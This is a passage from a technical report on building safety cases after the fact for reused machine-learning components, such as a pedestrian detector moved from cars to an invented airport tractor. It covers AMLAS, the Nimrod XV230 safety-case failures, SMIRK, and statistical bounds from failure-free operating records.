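| Model file and version record | The tractor runs exactly the same file | Valid, once somebody has compared the files |
| Street tests | Daylight, people upright, camera at windscreen height | Invalid |
| Measured processing speed | The detector runs on the car's computer | Invalid |
| Tests in simulated rain | Drops fall on a windscreen with wipers | Unknown: nobody has studied drops on the tractor's bare lens |
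| Check of 2,000 training labels | The sample included dark images | Unknown: the supplier has not replied |

"Unknown" is worth keeping as a separate status because a phone call to the supplier may be enough to resolve it. If the supplier says that all 2,000 images showed daylight, the label check becomes invalid for this claim. An item still unknown when the assessor has to decide should count as missing.

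Whether existing test results can support a safety case depends on the claim being made as well as on the results themselves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, use the example of YOLOv3, an object detector that many teams reuse. Tests on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, can support the claim that YOLOv3 processes at least 20 images per second on representative hardware. They are unlikely to support a claim about its accuracy in a particular job, because general photographs seldom represent the place where it will work. In another example, a version retrained to detect traffic lights found at least 87 per cent of the lights in its test data. To use that figure, a team has to argue that the lights in the data resemble those on its own roads and that the retraining did no harm.

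To fill the largest gap, the tractor team could run night trials with dummies. If the detector failed in one approach out of 100, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. About 300 approaches without a failure would therefore support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. One failure would raise the number needed to about 470. Both figures assume the trials are independent and have the same mix of postures, clothes, lighting and weather as real encounters.

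Restricting the tractor's use may take less work than running a test. If the airport agrees to keep the tractor parked in wet weather, the required distance falls from 8 metres to about 5.4, and the team no longer needs the simulated-rain results. A light sensor can easily monitor the apron lights and stop the tractor if they fail.

The gaps in the evidence for this invented claim might include the absence of any trial covering people lying flat, any difference between dummies and people, and the lack of proof that the detector and the scanner are independent. The team should enter each gap in a hazard record with an owner and, where possible, a date. The assessor may still approve the tractor, but would then be accepting the risks listed in that record.

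### Contracts for reusable pieces of argument

Sorting old evidence takes less work if the first developer wrote down the assumptions in a form the next team can check. A contract is one such form. It pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees that hold when those assumptions are true. In *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) attach evidence to such contracts so that parts of a safety argument can move to a new system with the component. They cite estimates that verification records cost more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical software, which gives developers a strong financial reason to try this.

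The introductory example is a component that steadies a fluctuating sensor reading, such as the fuel level in a moving vehicle. Its contract assumes, among other things, that the reading is between 0 and 5, that its error is at most 10 per cent, and that fewer than three wrong values arrive in a row. Under these conditions, the component guarantees an output within 2 per cent of an ideal sensor's. The evidence is a simulation under the same conditions, with an argument for why engineers can trust the simulator.

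Šljivo and colleagues distinguish strong contracts from weak ones. A strong contract's assumptions, such as a minimum amount of memory, must hold in every system that uses the component. A weak contract adds assumptions that hold only in some systems, and its guarantee applies only there. A program's timing on a particular processor would belong in a weak contract. A new system can reuse evidence only if the system meets every assumption in the contract that the evidence supports.

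Šljivo and colleagues tried the method on a compact wheel-loader, a construction vehicle that has a lifting arm and often works near pedestrians. The hazard was unintended movement of the arm. The arm's control software included an automatic positioning component that engineers had developed separately from the vehicle. The researchers wrote rules that linked failures on the component's inputs to failures on its outputs. The failures included a missing value, a signal when none was due, and a value that was slightly or grossly wrong.

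The rules showed that the positioning component passes on wrong values, so a grossly wrong reading from the angle sensor may lead to a grossly wrong movement command. The corresponding weak contract therefore guarantees a command free of gross errors only if the angle reading and the stored target position are also free of them. On the wheel-loader, the surrounding system met these assumptions with two angle sensors, a monitor that compared their readings with each other and with earlier ones, and an error-detecting code that protected the stored position.

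In the old analysis, the developers had considered that the request to start automatic positioning might be missing or arrive by mistake, but not that it might have a wrong value. The strong contract therefore included an explicit assumption that the value would not be wrong. A system in which it could be wrong would need a new analysis, or a wrapper that turned the wrong value into a failure the old analysis covered. Stating such assumptions explicitly is the most useful idea in the method, because readers can easily think that a failure missing from an inherited analysis was ruled out.

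This example shows that the bookkeeping works on a realistic design, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting argument was correct. Šljivo and colleagues had no access to the code and worked out the failure rules from a description of the system, so they could not fully establish that the rules were correct or complete. They applied the method to only part of one controller. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they found it hard to write enough of them for a realistic component. They also warn that wrongly reusing evidence can create false confidence and an unsafe system.

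The method is even harder to apply to a learned component. One of the wheel-loader rules was that the positioning component creates no failures of its own, so good inputs give good outputs. That rule would be false for the hypothetical detector, which may miss a person in a sharp, correctly exposed picture. The rules are also deterministic, meaning that a given combination of input failures always has the same result. For a detector, a realistic guarantee is a rate, such as at most 1 per cent of people missed in daylight with the camera at windscreen height.

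Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept this in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They recommend contracts that allow for probabilities and uncertainty, and describe them as records of what engineers expect, not formal guarantees in themselves. If an assumption fails during operation, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded. They also want engineers to version each contract and revise it along with the model, the training data and the operating conditions. The approach is sensible, but it is still a proposal, and a contract can include only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. If the invented detector partly relied on the shadows people cast on streets, its contract would probably not mention shadows.

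### Retraining without starting again

If the tractor maker decides to fine-tune the detector on night images after all, current practice would be to repeat the whole of AMLAS. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues look for a way to do less work in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 workshop paper by four of the developers of AMLAS. They were inspired by transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. In transfer assurance, engineers would similarly keep some parts of the safety case and reassess the others.

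Before any retraining, the team builds the first safety case with AMLAS, then goes through its assumptions, context and evidence to find the conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. The team designs a monitor for each condition. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, the monitor should detect children's voices. A moisture sensor could warn that fog has reduced the accuracy of a road-sign detector below a safe level.

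When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this step. The team may decide to place a new restriction on the system without changing the model. If the model needs retraining, the team plans the training and re-assurance together, repeats the affected AMLAS activities, and updates the monitors.

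Monitoring a camera-based component is difficult because software can't easily detect a change in the kind of images it receives, and nobody is there to confirm what each image showed. Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect checks. A detected pedestrian should not vanish from one frame to the next, and a 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection. Frequent emergency stops may also be an early sign of a problem.

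Another of their monitors counts how often a component reports a certain class of object, to check an assumption about how often the system encounters such objects. The count can mislead because it comes from the component itself. If twice as many people walked across the invented apron at night and the detector missed half of them, the count would stay the same. The tractor team should take its count from the bumper scanner instead.

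A retrospective team can start using this part of the method immediately, because the "assumption" column of its evidence list already lists what to monitor.

Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a model that learns in steps, or guidance on when to collect more data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use. They suggest that new assurance work on old data and on the fixed layers may be unnecessary. This is convincing for the old data, because retraining the model does not make the existing labels less accurate. The same reasoning does not extend to the fixed layers. Every detection also passes through the retrained layers, so any detection may change, including those unrelated to the new images.

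A cautious compromise would be to reuse the arguments about the old data but repeat every test of the model's behaviour. Running a new model on stored images takes little work compared with collecting and labelling them. Physical trials take more, and the tractor team would have good reason to object to repeating 300 night approaches after each small update. But the team has no good basis for skipping them until someone can show which behaviours a partial retraining leaves unchanged.

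### Defeaters and templates for change

Contracts and monitors protect the assumptions that a team has written down. To find the others, someone has to challenge the safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues use two kinds from informal logic. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

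For the claim about the invented detector, a video of it missing a crouching dummy at 6 metres would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater might be that every dummy in the night trials wore a clean reflective vest, while some of the airport's vests are years old and dirty. The detector may work well on people in dirty vests, but the trials did not test this. Another undercutting defeater would be that someone had fine-tuned the detector on photographs from the trial site.

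Defeaters are especially valuable in retrospective work because the component may have run for years without trouble and everyone involved would like to keep it. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's ageing Nimrod aircraft suffered from a general assumption that the design was safe. To counter this kind of bias, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. The job suits someone who did not write the original argument.

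In one approach, the team shows defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, in the argument diagram next to the claims they threaten. As evidence arrives, the team may answer a defeater and turn it into a supporting claim. In the worked example about changes to a learned component, the evidence from repeated verification might not be enough, so the doubt stays visible. Under the proposal, answered defeaters also stay as a record of how the case developed, which would help the next team that reuses the component. The approach has no settled way to calculate how much confidence a case loses from its open defeaters, and in many situations engineers are expected to judge this qualitatively.

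Their template for change divides the claim that a system will stay safe into three smaller claims: the people concerned have agreed on adequate changes, engineers will make and deploy those changes correctly, and the organisation has adequate procedures for handling change. Changes to learned components get a separate branch, because the ordinary procedures may be enough for everything else. The template also covers gradual fleet updates, during which vehicles with different versions of the model may have to work safely side by side.

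These are some of the defeaters that Bloomfield and colleagues list for changes, with possible responses:

| Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Engineers can't trace a change in the model to a requirement | More testing, including repeats of old tests |
| It is hard to define test cases for a modified model | Choose cases from an analysis of the change's effects |
| Nobody can certify the updated system | State requirements clearly; compare the risks of updating and not updating |
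| Sensors lose their calibration over the years | Monitoring, maintenance and regular tests on site |
| Practicable controls on changes to the model may not exist | Release the update in stages |

Repeating the old tests can catch a lost ability if those tests covered it. Releasing an update in stages limits the number of people at risk, but the first stage still exposes people nearby to a model not yet proven in use. On the invented apron, the first tractors with a new model should have a driver ready to brake. Comparing updating with not updating is the most useful of these responses, since a team may treat the old model as safe just because keeping it requires no sign-off.

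In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, mostly about AI safety cases, and found that no more than about 10 per cent linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions by management. Their templates therefore include update triggers, which are events that oblige the team to check a claim again. They focus mainly on generative AI, but update triggers suit a detector just as well. In the invented case, triggers could include a new camera, a new lighting contract at the airport, or a notice from the supplier that it has changed the model.

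Lee and colleagues also discuss arguing that a new system is safe because it resembles an old one that has been safe, an argument that will tempt almost every team that reuses a component. They regard such analogies as a way to start a case before enough direct evidence exists, and warn that they weaken as the systems diverge in design or context. In their example, a new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so its makers infer that the new tool is safe.

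Even their example overstates the similarity, because a new interface can change how closely doctors check the tool's answers. Hawkins and colleagues treat that scrutiny as a factor in what the component has to achieve. The analogy is weaker for the invented tractor, where the camera position, the lighting, the people's postures and the brakes have all changed. The analogy might justify the cost of testing the detector on the apron, but it can't replace the tests.

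## What case reports and surveys found when evidence was sought afterwards

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The type had been in service since 1969, but its safety case was only about eighteen months old. The aircraft contained no machine-learning component, but few retrospective safety cases are as fully documented in public, because an independent review later examined how the organisations involved had produced this one.

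### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that three design changes had played a crucial part in the loss. The manufacturer had fitted a duct for hot engine air in about 1969, extra air conditioning supplied by that duct in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel most probably overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment where it met the hot duct.

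According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve and the duct were both operating as designed. If so, the aircraft burned without any technical failure, and a search limited to malfunctions could not have found the hazard. Haddon-Cave's second most likely fuel source, however, was a leaking pipe coupling, which would have been a technical failure.

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

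According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups, so the shares overlap and the unfinished total was between 40 and 70 per cent. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose the number of unfinished entries. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.

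The hazard log had an entry for the source of ignition two years before the fire. Nobody had recorded the overflow valve as a source of fuel, even though crews had seen fuel escape from it during refuelling. But the duct entry alone should have led to a proper investigation. Keil and colleagues' checklist experiment pointed to the problem of recorded hazards that change nothing, and H73 is a real case of it.

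The safety case also contained statements that were untrue of the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority gives these examples:

| Statement in the safety case | Situation on the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely in flight for air conditioning |
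| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Simple arithmetic would have shown the problem with the last statement. If the rate applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have needed 30 million flying hours a year to produce 30 leaks, equivalent to more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. If it applied to each coupling, the discrepancy would be smaller, but someone would still have had to count the couplings and compare the result with the maintenance records.

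Haddon-Cave attributed these failings to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this thought they were documenting what they already knew, so the work became a paper exercise. Any crew member could have corrected the statement about the duct, but staff at the Nimrod's main base did not know that the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

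The assumption can't be the whole explanation, though. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* reports that the Ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06. The project team had also put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. Tired or rushed people could have made many of the same mistakes even if they had believed the aircraft was dangerous.

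The errors in the Nimrod case were mismatches between a document and a vehicle. A team that reuses a learned component can easily repeat them, although the case does not show how to test a neural network. Suppose the invented baggage tractor inherits a safety case in which the car's forward radar backs up the pedestrian detector. If the tractor has no radar, that control does not exist, just as the Nimrod's fire suppression system did not, and an engineer could discover this by walking round the vehicle with the list of controls. An error about how the vehicle is used is harder to see from an office. The case might assume that the apron lights are always on, when the night shift knows that the airport turns half of them off between flights.

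### Whether the method or the practice was at fault

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, rename them "Risk Cases", and make them more focused and proportionate. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary of the review by the consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles under the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also proposed an independent authority for military airworthiness. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still calls the document a safety case in its manual.

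One of his criticisms applies directly to retrospective work. He wrote that safety cases for old aircraft were often little more than "archaeological exercises" in decades-old design and compliance documents. A team that inherits a finished model also has to search old records to find out which tests and assumptions exist. The Nimrod safety case went wrong by treating such records as a description of the current aircraft. Marking each inherited item as valid, invalid or unknown for the new use guards against this mistake, provided that someone checks the marks against the vehicle.

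Defenders of safety cases reply that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case ignored almost everything that good practice requires. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described several of the same faults in an article in January 2008, more than a year before the review, and Haddon-Cave endorsed it. Kelly blamed the way people used safety cases, for example when they wrote one just to have it on the shelf or to satisfy a standard clause by clause. Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports this defence, because he believed that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is plausible, because the evidence about escaping fuel and the duct already existed. *Safety Cases*, a review of research on the method, also argues that some objections rest on false premises.

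The defence is convincing about the specific errors, since nothing in the method requires anyone to invent a fire suppression system. It is less convincing about the incentive to reach a favourable answer, because the people who want to operate a system are the ones who must argue that it is safe. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still requires safety cases and tells its inspectors to learn from the Nimrod. But its list of common problems in nuclear safety cases includes a "good news culture", old facilities described as originally designed, and early assumptions later treated as facts. Different people working under a different regulator had developed the same habits, so the Nimrod team's incompetence can't fully explain them. And if defenders attribute every failure to misuse, no failure can count as evidence against the method.

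The defence is weakest for retrospective cases. Kelly's first piece of advice is to start early enough to influence the design. A thorough analysis done later, he warned, may reveal problems that leave only an expensive redesign, restrictions on use, or an "apologetic safety case", which assembles whatever evidence is available and explains why each defect is acceptable. A team with a sealed detector can't start early, so it always risks producing an apologetic case. ONR's advice to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe" and the counter-case that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest are both good correctives.

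Independent assessors need the same attitude, but reuse makes their job harder. In *Independently Assessing Legacy Safety Systems*, Furse, Vickers and Edwards (2007) list the difficulties of deciding how much old operating claims are worth and of dealing with suppliers who have their own assessors. An assessor who accepts somebody else's approval without reading the evidence behind it adds very little to the assessment.

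### SMIRK, a safety case planned from the start

By contrast, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* while they were building the learned component. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and brakes the car for them, and it runs only in an industry-grade simulator. It uses a detector from the YOLO family of neural networks and a separate check for images unlike the training data. The team followed AMLAS, the six-stage method from York, and believed they were the first to apply it comprehensively without its developers.

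AMLAS produces 34 artefacts, which are the documents, datasets, models and results that a safety case cites as evidence. They include the system's safety requirements, a description of where it will operate, the model, and the scenarios for testing it after integration. Borg and colleagues chose minimal operating conditions and still produced a large safety case. A team that recertifies a model for a real airport would need at least as much evidence, but might inherit only a model file and a test report.

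The SMIRK team kept separate data for training, for tests during development, and for final verification. It also tested the whole braking system in simulated driving, because many safety violations don't show up when engineers test a model on stored images. The invented tractor has the same problem, since its detector and brake controller can each meet their requirements while the tractor still runs somebody over. Borg and colleagues claim to have demonstrated sufficient evidence for SMIRK's learned component, but this is the developers' own judgement about a simulated car in a narrow set of conditions and does not amount to approval for road use.

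They also found that a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images that teach a model what is not a pedestrian. This may be because a simulated street contains only the objects that someone modelled, while a real one has posters of people, coats on hangers and oddly shaped bushes. A detector that raises no false alarms in the simulator may still brake for a coat on a real street. For the tractor, simulation could help with crouching workers but would be a poor guide to whether the detector mistakes folded tarpaulins for people.

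Another of their lessons is that the evaluation of object detection is unintuitive enough to need internal training. A common measure, intersection over union, compares the predicted box with the correct one:

intersection over union = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes.

Suppose the correct box is one unit wide and two units tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size a quarter of a unit to the side. The boxes share an area of 1.5 and together cover 2.5, so the score is 0.6. If the shift is half a unit, they share 1 and cover 3, and the score falls to 0.33. With a pass mark of 0.5, the second box counts as a missed person and usually also as a false detection, although a vehicle might brake correctly in both cases. An inherited miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the pass mark.

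Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing among candidate models encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. For example, the formula may favour a model that misses fewer people or one that causes fewer needless stops. Someone who inherits the chosen model without the formula can't tell which the team preferred. SMIRK's safety case and software are public, so readers can look up such choices.

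### What two healthcare manufacturers could supply

Most companies' safety records fall between the Nimrod's, which contained false statements, and SMIRK's, which was complete. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the existing practice of two manufacturers. The project brought together the University of York, two companies and NHS Digital, then the technology body of England's health service. Manufacturer A's model acts as the second reader of mammograms and helps radiologists decide whom to recall for suspected cancer. Manufacturer B's model identified patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and the company's staff then coached them. The researchers held three one-hour workshops with each manufacturer and asked questions about every stage of AMLAS.

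| AMLAS asks for | What the manufacturers had | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A scope based on the hazards of the whole system | Similar material, prepared for regulators and internal checks | Distinct artefacts in some cases |
| Safety requirements for the model | Performance and robustness targets | An explicit link from the system's safety requirements |
| Data that meet safety requirements | Separate data for training and evaluation, from real healthcare settings | Explicit safety requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
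| A model chosen to meet the safety requirements | Repeated training and testing, with discussion of trade-offs | A connection between the performance targets and the safety of the wider system |

The missing link in the second row matters most. Manufacturer B required an "area under the curve" above 0.80. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who needs care than to one who does not. The number of high-risk patients the model misses also depends on the score at which somebody decides to act, so this measure alone does not determine it. Manufacturer B also wanted no missed cases associated with extreme events such as death. That target is closer to a hazard, but no finite test can show that a model meets it. If the model missed none of 100 such patients in a test, the result would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 3 per cent at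 the usual 95 per cent level.

Manufacturer A's model worked alongside a human reader, so its overall sensitivity could also be misleading. A second reader helps most by catching cancers that the first reader misses. If the model had trouble with the same images as the radiologist, it could detect 90 per cent of all cancers but few of those the radiologist missed. The company recognised that safety involves more than performance figures and said that it addressed the other aspects through careful deployment and new workflows.

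A manufacturer can write the missing argument later, but it then has to explain why a target chosen for other reasons is also safe. If the target is too low, the model needs further work or a narrower use. There may also be obstacles inside the company. Manufacturer B remarked that machine-learning engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as additional work. Manufacturer A could say little about how regulatory requirements had driven its trade-offs, for intellectual property reasons. A customer who reuses its model might also learn little about them.

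Manufacturer A ran the current model on local data at each new site and recalibrated it if necessary, the one habit it had that suits reuse well. The safety case should then treat the recalibrated model as a separate version.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was clearly useful but needed supplementary guidance for healthcare. Two manufacturers are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers had selected companies that were deploying their models or ready to do so. In the workshops, the researchers recorded what the companies said about their practice, but no independent assessor judged whether the companies' evidence was good enough.

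NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* addresses several of the gaps. It tells manufacturers to involve clinicians from the start, justify each performance measure, and set a safety requirement for changes in the data after deployment. It also tells them to agree with each hospital on who will monitor and modify the model. For qualities that are hard to measure, such as trust, it recommends defining requirements early "rather than retrospectively".

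### What accompanies a published model

Many teams never meet the developers of the model they reuse, and their main source may be a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a large public repository, in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Missing limitations and evaluation sections are a serious problem for recertification, because they should describe where the model works badly and the evidence for this.

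In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined how about 450,000 model cards covered risks. Only 14 per cent of the cards mentioned risks, and 96 per cent of those copied the text from a small set of other cards. About 0.6 per cent of all the cards, or one in 180, therefore had original text about risks.

A developer who fine-tunes a model may reasonably copy its warnings because they still apply, but fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses that the copied text can't describe. The invented tractor team might download a detector whose documentation includes a paragraph about bias in web photographs, written for the original model, but doesn't mention that later training made the detector miss people on the ground.

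Neither count shows what a supplier would provide under contract for a safety-critical product. Most models in a public repository are experiments or variants not intended for vehicles, and a commercial supplier may keep detailed records private. Still, the counts give a team good reason to ask for specific records before choosing a free model, and to budget for producing the missing evidence itself.

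Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components*, propose making model cards mandatory when a company reuses pretrained components across a family of products. The cards would state the model's primary use, uses outside its scope, the kinds of product it supports and the computing resources it needs. They also propose a profile of how performance varies with context. In their example, the profile of an online shop's fraud detector gives an accuracy range of 0.88 to 0.95, but an accuracy of 0.75 for international transactions at weekends. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a new user should ask for figures by context, because the summary range leaves out the condition in which the component performs worst.

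### What happens to the evidence after a change

Even good documents go out of date, and an impact analysis after each change should show which ones need attention. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) review earlier research on this work. They report that De la Vara and colleagues (2016) surveyed 97 practitioners and found insufficient tool support. They also describe a separate set of 14 interviews, in which practitioners had difficulty understanding the purpose of impact analyses, were overwhelmed by the information they had to process, and struggled to trust and update earlier analyses.

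The problem of trusting earlier analyses matters especially in reuse. Suppose the road-car company changed its camera in 2024 and concluded that the detector needed no new night tests. The tractor team would need to know why. The engineers may have compared thousands of images, or they may have assumed that headlights would be on. If they recorded only "no impact", the tractor team has to repeat the analysis or ask someone who remembers it.

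Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 safety practitioners, whose answers suggested that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory. This may work tolerably well while a project keeps its staff, but less well when a component moves to another company. The survey measured practitioners' opinions, so it can't show whether decisions based on memory are worse than those based on documents.

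For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people about safety assurance cases, also called safety cases. The interviewees included developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency, and they rated the importance of each benefit and difficulty from 1 to 5. Clearer communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. One analyst said that writing down an argument exposes assumptions and prompts the question "do we have evidence that it is true?"

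Participants rated the size of safety cases as the greatest difficulty, followed by managing change. They also complained of incomplete information, which they traced to flawed requirements, insufficient test coverage and broken links between documents. Some worried that the method's flexibility allows manufacturers to overlook or omit awkward aspects of safety. Seven of the nine advised starting early and updating the safety case along with the software.

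A retrospective team can't follow the first half of that advice, but it can follow the second half from the day it receives the component. It can include outside reviewers and people who are not software developers, which the participants also suggested. The Nimrod's air and ground crews would have been ideal for this.

Only one in five of the 45 people Cheng and colleagues invited took part, and those with a strong interest in safety cases were probably more likely to accept. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the problems committed users encounter than of the average opinion of the method. Still, committed users have little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

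### How often safety cases fail, and whether they prevent accidents

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for safety cases from these sources. The Nimrod's safety case became public because an aircraft caught fire and the government ordered a review. An equally poor safety case for a system that hasn't had an accident may go unread for decades. Successes are also hard to identify, because nobody investigates an accident that a safety case prevented. Surveys don't fill the gap, since they record what practitioners do and believe without linking individual safety cases to later accidents.

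Accident reports may not help much even when they exist. Before their survey, Gleirscher and Nyokabi had analysed more than 370 reports from aviation, railways and the car industry and found that they generally gave little information about subtle root causes. A weak safety argument could easily be one of those causes. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight, and *Safety Cases* likewise found little empirical evidence of their benefits. The effect of safety cases on accidents is therefore unknown.

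Directly comparing systems with and without safety cases would require many accidents. If safety cases halve the accident rate and both groups have equal operating time, researchers would need about 46 accidents in the group without safety cases and 23 in the other to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the group without safety cases has one accident per million hours, each group would need 46 million hours of operation. The groups would also have to be alike in other respects, which is unlikely when regulators demand safety cases for the most dangerous systems.

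Researchers could more easily test whether a safety case helps people find errors, a benefit that the method's defenders claim. They could take SMIRK's public case, remove some evidence or insert a false control like the Nimrod's fire suppression system, and give the altered version to one group of reviewers. A second group could receive the same evidence without the structured argument. Researchers could then compare how many planted errors each group found, although this would not measure the effect on accident rates.

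## What a record of past operation can prove about a new use

A supplier with limited test records may still have years of service without an accident. In the invented case, the road-car company reports 200,000 hours of driving in which no car hit a person whom the pedestrian detector had missed. The tractor's maker wants to know how much of that record it can use.

### The bound from a failure-free record

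If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t.

For 200,000 hours the bound is 1.5 failures in 100,000 hours, or one in about 67,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. To support a target of one failure in a million hours, the company would need about 3 million hours, fifteen times what it has. The same rule applies to individual trials, which is why about 300 night approaches without a failure supported a claim of at most one failure in 100.

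An informative annex of IEC 61508 contains a table of such figures, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint before criticising it. At 95 per cent confidence, the hours needed run from 3 million for the lowest integrity level to 3 billion for the highest. At 99 per cent, the 3 becomes 4.6. (The reprinted table has 460,000 hours for the lowest level at 99 per cent. That must be a slip for 4.6 million, since more confidence can't take fewer hours.)

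The arithmetic takes a good deal for granted:

- The failure rate is constant, and one failure-free hour does not make the next more or less likely to be failure-free.
- Somebody would have noticed and recorded every dangerous failure.
- The model, the surrounding software and the hardware stayed the same throughout.
- Future hours will resemble past ones.

The second assumption is doubtful for the invented car, because it has a driver. If drivers braked in time for 99 out of every 100 people whom the detector dangerously missed, the rate of dangerous misses would be 100 times the recorded accident rate. The tractor's maker needs to know whether the company counted accidents or misses.

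It also matters whether the hours of operation are independent. If the 200,000 hours came from a few cars on the same commuter routes, many of those hours repeated nearly the same scenes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software whose failure probability is too high may still be very likely to pass a long test. They derived bounds that allow for doubt about the assumption.

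### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose 5 per cent of the car's hours were at night, against 40 per cent of the tractor's. Suppose also, generously, that the detector's failure rate by day is the same on both vehicles, and likewise its rate by night. The new overall rate is then

Σ (new share × rate) = Σ (new share / old share) × (old share × rate),

which can't exceed the old overall rate multiplied by the largest ratio of new share to old share. For daytime the ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63. For night it is 40/5, or 8. The bound therefore worsens eightfold, from 1.5 in 100,000 to 1.2 in 10,000 per hour.

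This worst case occurs if all the detector's failures happen in the dark. The car spent only 10,000 hours in the dark, so the record allows a night-time rate of up to 3 failures per 10,000 hours. The tractor spends 40 per cent of its time in the dark, where that rate would apply.

The company would need 24 million hours on the road, with the same mix of day and night, to bring the tractor's bound down to one in a million. Another 10,000 failure-free hours in cars would lower the bound only from 1.2 to 1.14 in 10,000, but 10,000 failure-free hours on the tractor would lower it to about 0.86 in 10,000, because 4,000 of them would be at night.

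Hours may also be the wrong unit. A detector can miss a person only when one is present, so it would be more sensible to count encounters with people. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the tractor's encounters happen at night, compared with 5 per cent of the car's, so the largest ratio would be 12.

The method does not work for a condition the component has never operated in. If the tractor works in de-icing spray and the car never did, the old share is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. Even a billion hours on dry streets would not rule out the detector failing every time in the spray. Ariane 4's flights likewise gave no information about how the reused software would behave at Ariane 5's higher horizontal velocities.

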